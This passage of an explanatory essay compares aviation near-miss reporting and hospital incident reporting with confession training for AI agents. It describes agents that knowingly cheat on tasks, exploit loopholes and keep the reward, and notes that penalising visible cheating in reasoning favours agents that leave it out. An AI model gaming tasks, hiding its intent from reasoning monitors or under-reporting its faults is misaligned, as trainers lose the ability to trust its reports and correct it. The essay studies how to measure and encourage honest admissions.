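At first, one report gave everyone involved in an incident immunity from enforcement action. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this immunity while keeping reports anonymous. He said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

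John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

The two sides compromised. Since then, a report has protected only the person who files it, the FAA has still investigated after a report, and a recorded violation has counted against the pilot the next time. Eisenbraun worried that pilots with a violation on their record would stop reporting. The system received more than 5,000 reports a year at the time and 106,087 in 2023, so the narrower waiver clearly did not destroy it. But growth in air traffic and easier filing could hide a large loss of reports.

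### What hospital reports miss

Hospitals have many more errors to learn from, and researchers can compare their incident reports with an independent count of harm. Inspectors at the US health department identified cases of harm in a nationally representative sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those cases. Staff had reported only an estimated 14% of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

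Staff were no better at reporting serious harm. They reported two of the 18 cases that ended in permanent disability or death, according to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*. They reported none of the "never events", serious errors that should never happen, according to AHRQ's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

The number of incident reports, like the number of discovered cartels, would mean little without an independent count of actual cases. If a hospital halved the harm while its staff became twice as willing to report it, the hospital would receive as many reports as before. Administrators told the inspectors that incident reports gave incomplete information about how often harm occurs, but they relied on the reports because they valued the staff's accounts of what had happened.

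Fear does not seem to be the main reason staff fail to report harm. Administrators said that staff had not seen 61% of all the cases as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Employees who kept quiet out of fear might not have told the administrators so, but evidence from required reporting to state authorities also suggests that fear is not the main reason. Hospitals reported only 1% of harm events to the states, although about 12% met the states' requirements. The hospitals' internal reporting systems had missed most of the events that should have been passed on. HHS OIG therefore concluded in *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* that the problem was more a failure to notice harm than a failure to pass reports on.

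A second review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), covered every method, including checks of medical records, that hospitals used to find harm that occurred in October 2018. It therefore can't show whether staff reporting had improved since the 14% figure. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event harm, often calling it a known complication or side effect. Hospitals conceded that they should have caught 8% of the missed cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

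Hospitals did not necessarily learn from the cases they caught. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 caught cases about which the inspectors had enough information.

Some hospitals also run disclosure programmes, in which they tell patients about errors, apologise and may offer compensation before anyone sues. A fall in lawsuits after such a programme would benefit the hospital and perhaps its patients, but it would not show that staff had made fewer errors or disclosed more of them, because the number of lawsuits also depends on how patients feel the hospital treated them after an error.

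### Just culture

Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for a policy that excuses honest errors but still punishes recklessness. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial because two labels look alike is not punished, and the hospital changes the labels. A nurse who has fallen into the habit of skipping a check, without seeing the danger, gets coaching. A nurse who knows that skipping the check could kill a patient and skips it anyway, for no good reason, is punished. The policy is meant to keep people reporting errors without implying that all conduct will be excused.

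The ASRS waiver follows much of the logic of a just culture. The FAA treats filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that helps to prevent future violations, and it withholds the waiver for deliberate violations. But a just culture judges people by what they did and knew, regardless of the result, while the waiver also depends on luck. If two pilots make the same slip and one has an accident, only the other can get the waiver.

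Applied to AI agents, this policy would excuse an agent that misread an ambiguous task and penalise one that knew it was cheating. Some agents do seem to know, like those in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that called their own approach cheating. But penalising agents only when their reasoning showed this knowledge would favour attempts that left it out, as in Baker and colleagues' experiments. Pilots have a similar reason to describe a deliberate violation as an accident, but the FAA can check their account against radar records and witnesses.

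### Human reporters and trained models

The table compares these schemes with cartel leniency and with the confession training that OpenAI tested.

| | Cartel leniency | Aviation reports | Hospital incident reports | AI confession training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the report? | The authority, using evidence that the applicant supplies | Nobody verifies it, though analysts screen it and may phone the reporter | The hospital, if it investigates | A judge model scores it |
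| Does the reporter keep the gain? | Partly: no fine, but victims get compensation | There is seldom any gain | There is seldom any gain | Yes, the task reward stays |
| Can anyone identify the reporter? | Yes | Only until NASA removes the name | Depends on the hospital | Yes, the trainer has the whole record |
| Does intent matter? | Little, since collusion is deliberate | Yes, deliberate violations get no waiver | Yes, under a just culture | No, only the report's accuracy does |
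| How does the report change later behaviour? | It can break up the cartel and make partners wary | Authorities repair hazards and other crews learn | The hospital may change training or monitoring | Its score alters the model, and staff may repair the task |

Keeping reports separate from punishment is the lesson that carries over best to AI training. The FAA's near-miss scheme collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity, which fits the payoff model's prediction that penalising admissions makes silence more attractive. Confession training does something similar by not letting a confession change the task reward. Anonymity doesn't carry over, because a trainer always knows which model wrote a report, but it is less necessary when the trainer scores the confession and the task separately.

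Immunity encourages pilots to report errors because they already fear FAA penalties. A penalty in training works by changing the model, so if a model has never lost reward for admitting a fault, a promise not to penalise admissions changes nothing in its training. Feng and colleagues' small models varied widely in how often they admitted failure when they were not rewarded for it. A trainer who wants reliable admissions will probably have to reward them. Because rewards could encourage false admissions, the trainer, unlike NASA, needs a judge to check whether admissions are true.

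The comparison is also weaker for deliberate violations. The aviation record concerns people who did not mean to break a rule, and *ASRS* notes that voluntary schemes usually have to exclude deliberate unsafe acts. The record therefore supports protecting an agent that reports an ambiguous instruction, a broken test or its own mistake. An agent that exploits a loophole on purpose and keeps the reward is more like a cartel member, and the success of ASRS gives little reason to expect it to be honest.

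The hospital figures apply to both kinds of agent, because neither can report what it does not recognise as a fault. They also suggest a way to measure admissions. A developer could have people or stronger models audit a random sample of attempts for faults, then check what share of those faults the agent had reported. If the audit found 50 gamed attempts and the agent had admitted seven of them, the developer could estimate that it reported 14% of its gaming, however many confessions it had made.

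Trainers can investigate further than hospital inspectors because they can rerun the same episode. A trainer can restore the saved model and the task, then repeat the attempt with the loophole closed to see whether the agent's behaviour depended on it. The trainer can also ask the agent many times to report on a single gamed attempt, with and without a warning that admissions will reduce its reward. This would directly measure how a penalty affects honesty. Aviation regulators can't repeat a flight with the same crew and conditions under a different reporting rule, so they have to infer the effect from one scheme that collapsed and another that grew.

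Rerunning an episode is not always possible, because a trainer cannot reset an outside website or take back an email that the agent has sent. It also helps most with loopholes that the trainer already knows about. To find the others, a developer depends largely on agents reporting them, much as NASA learned of the hazard at Las Vegas from pilots who had got away with mistakes there and reported them.
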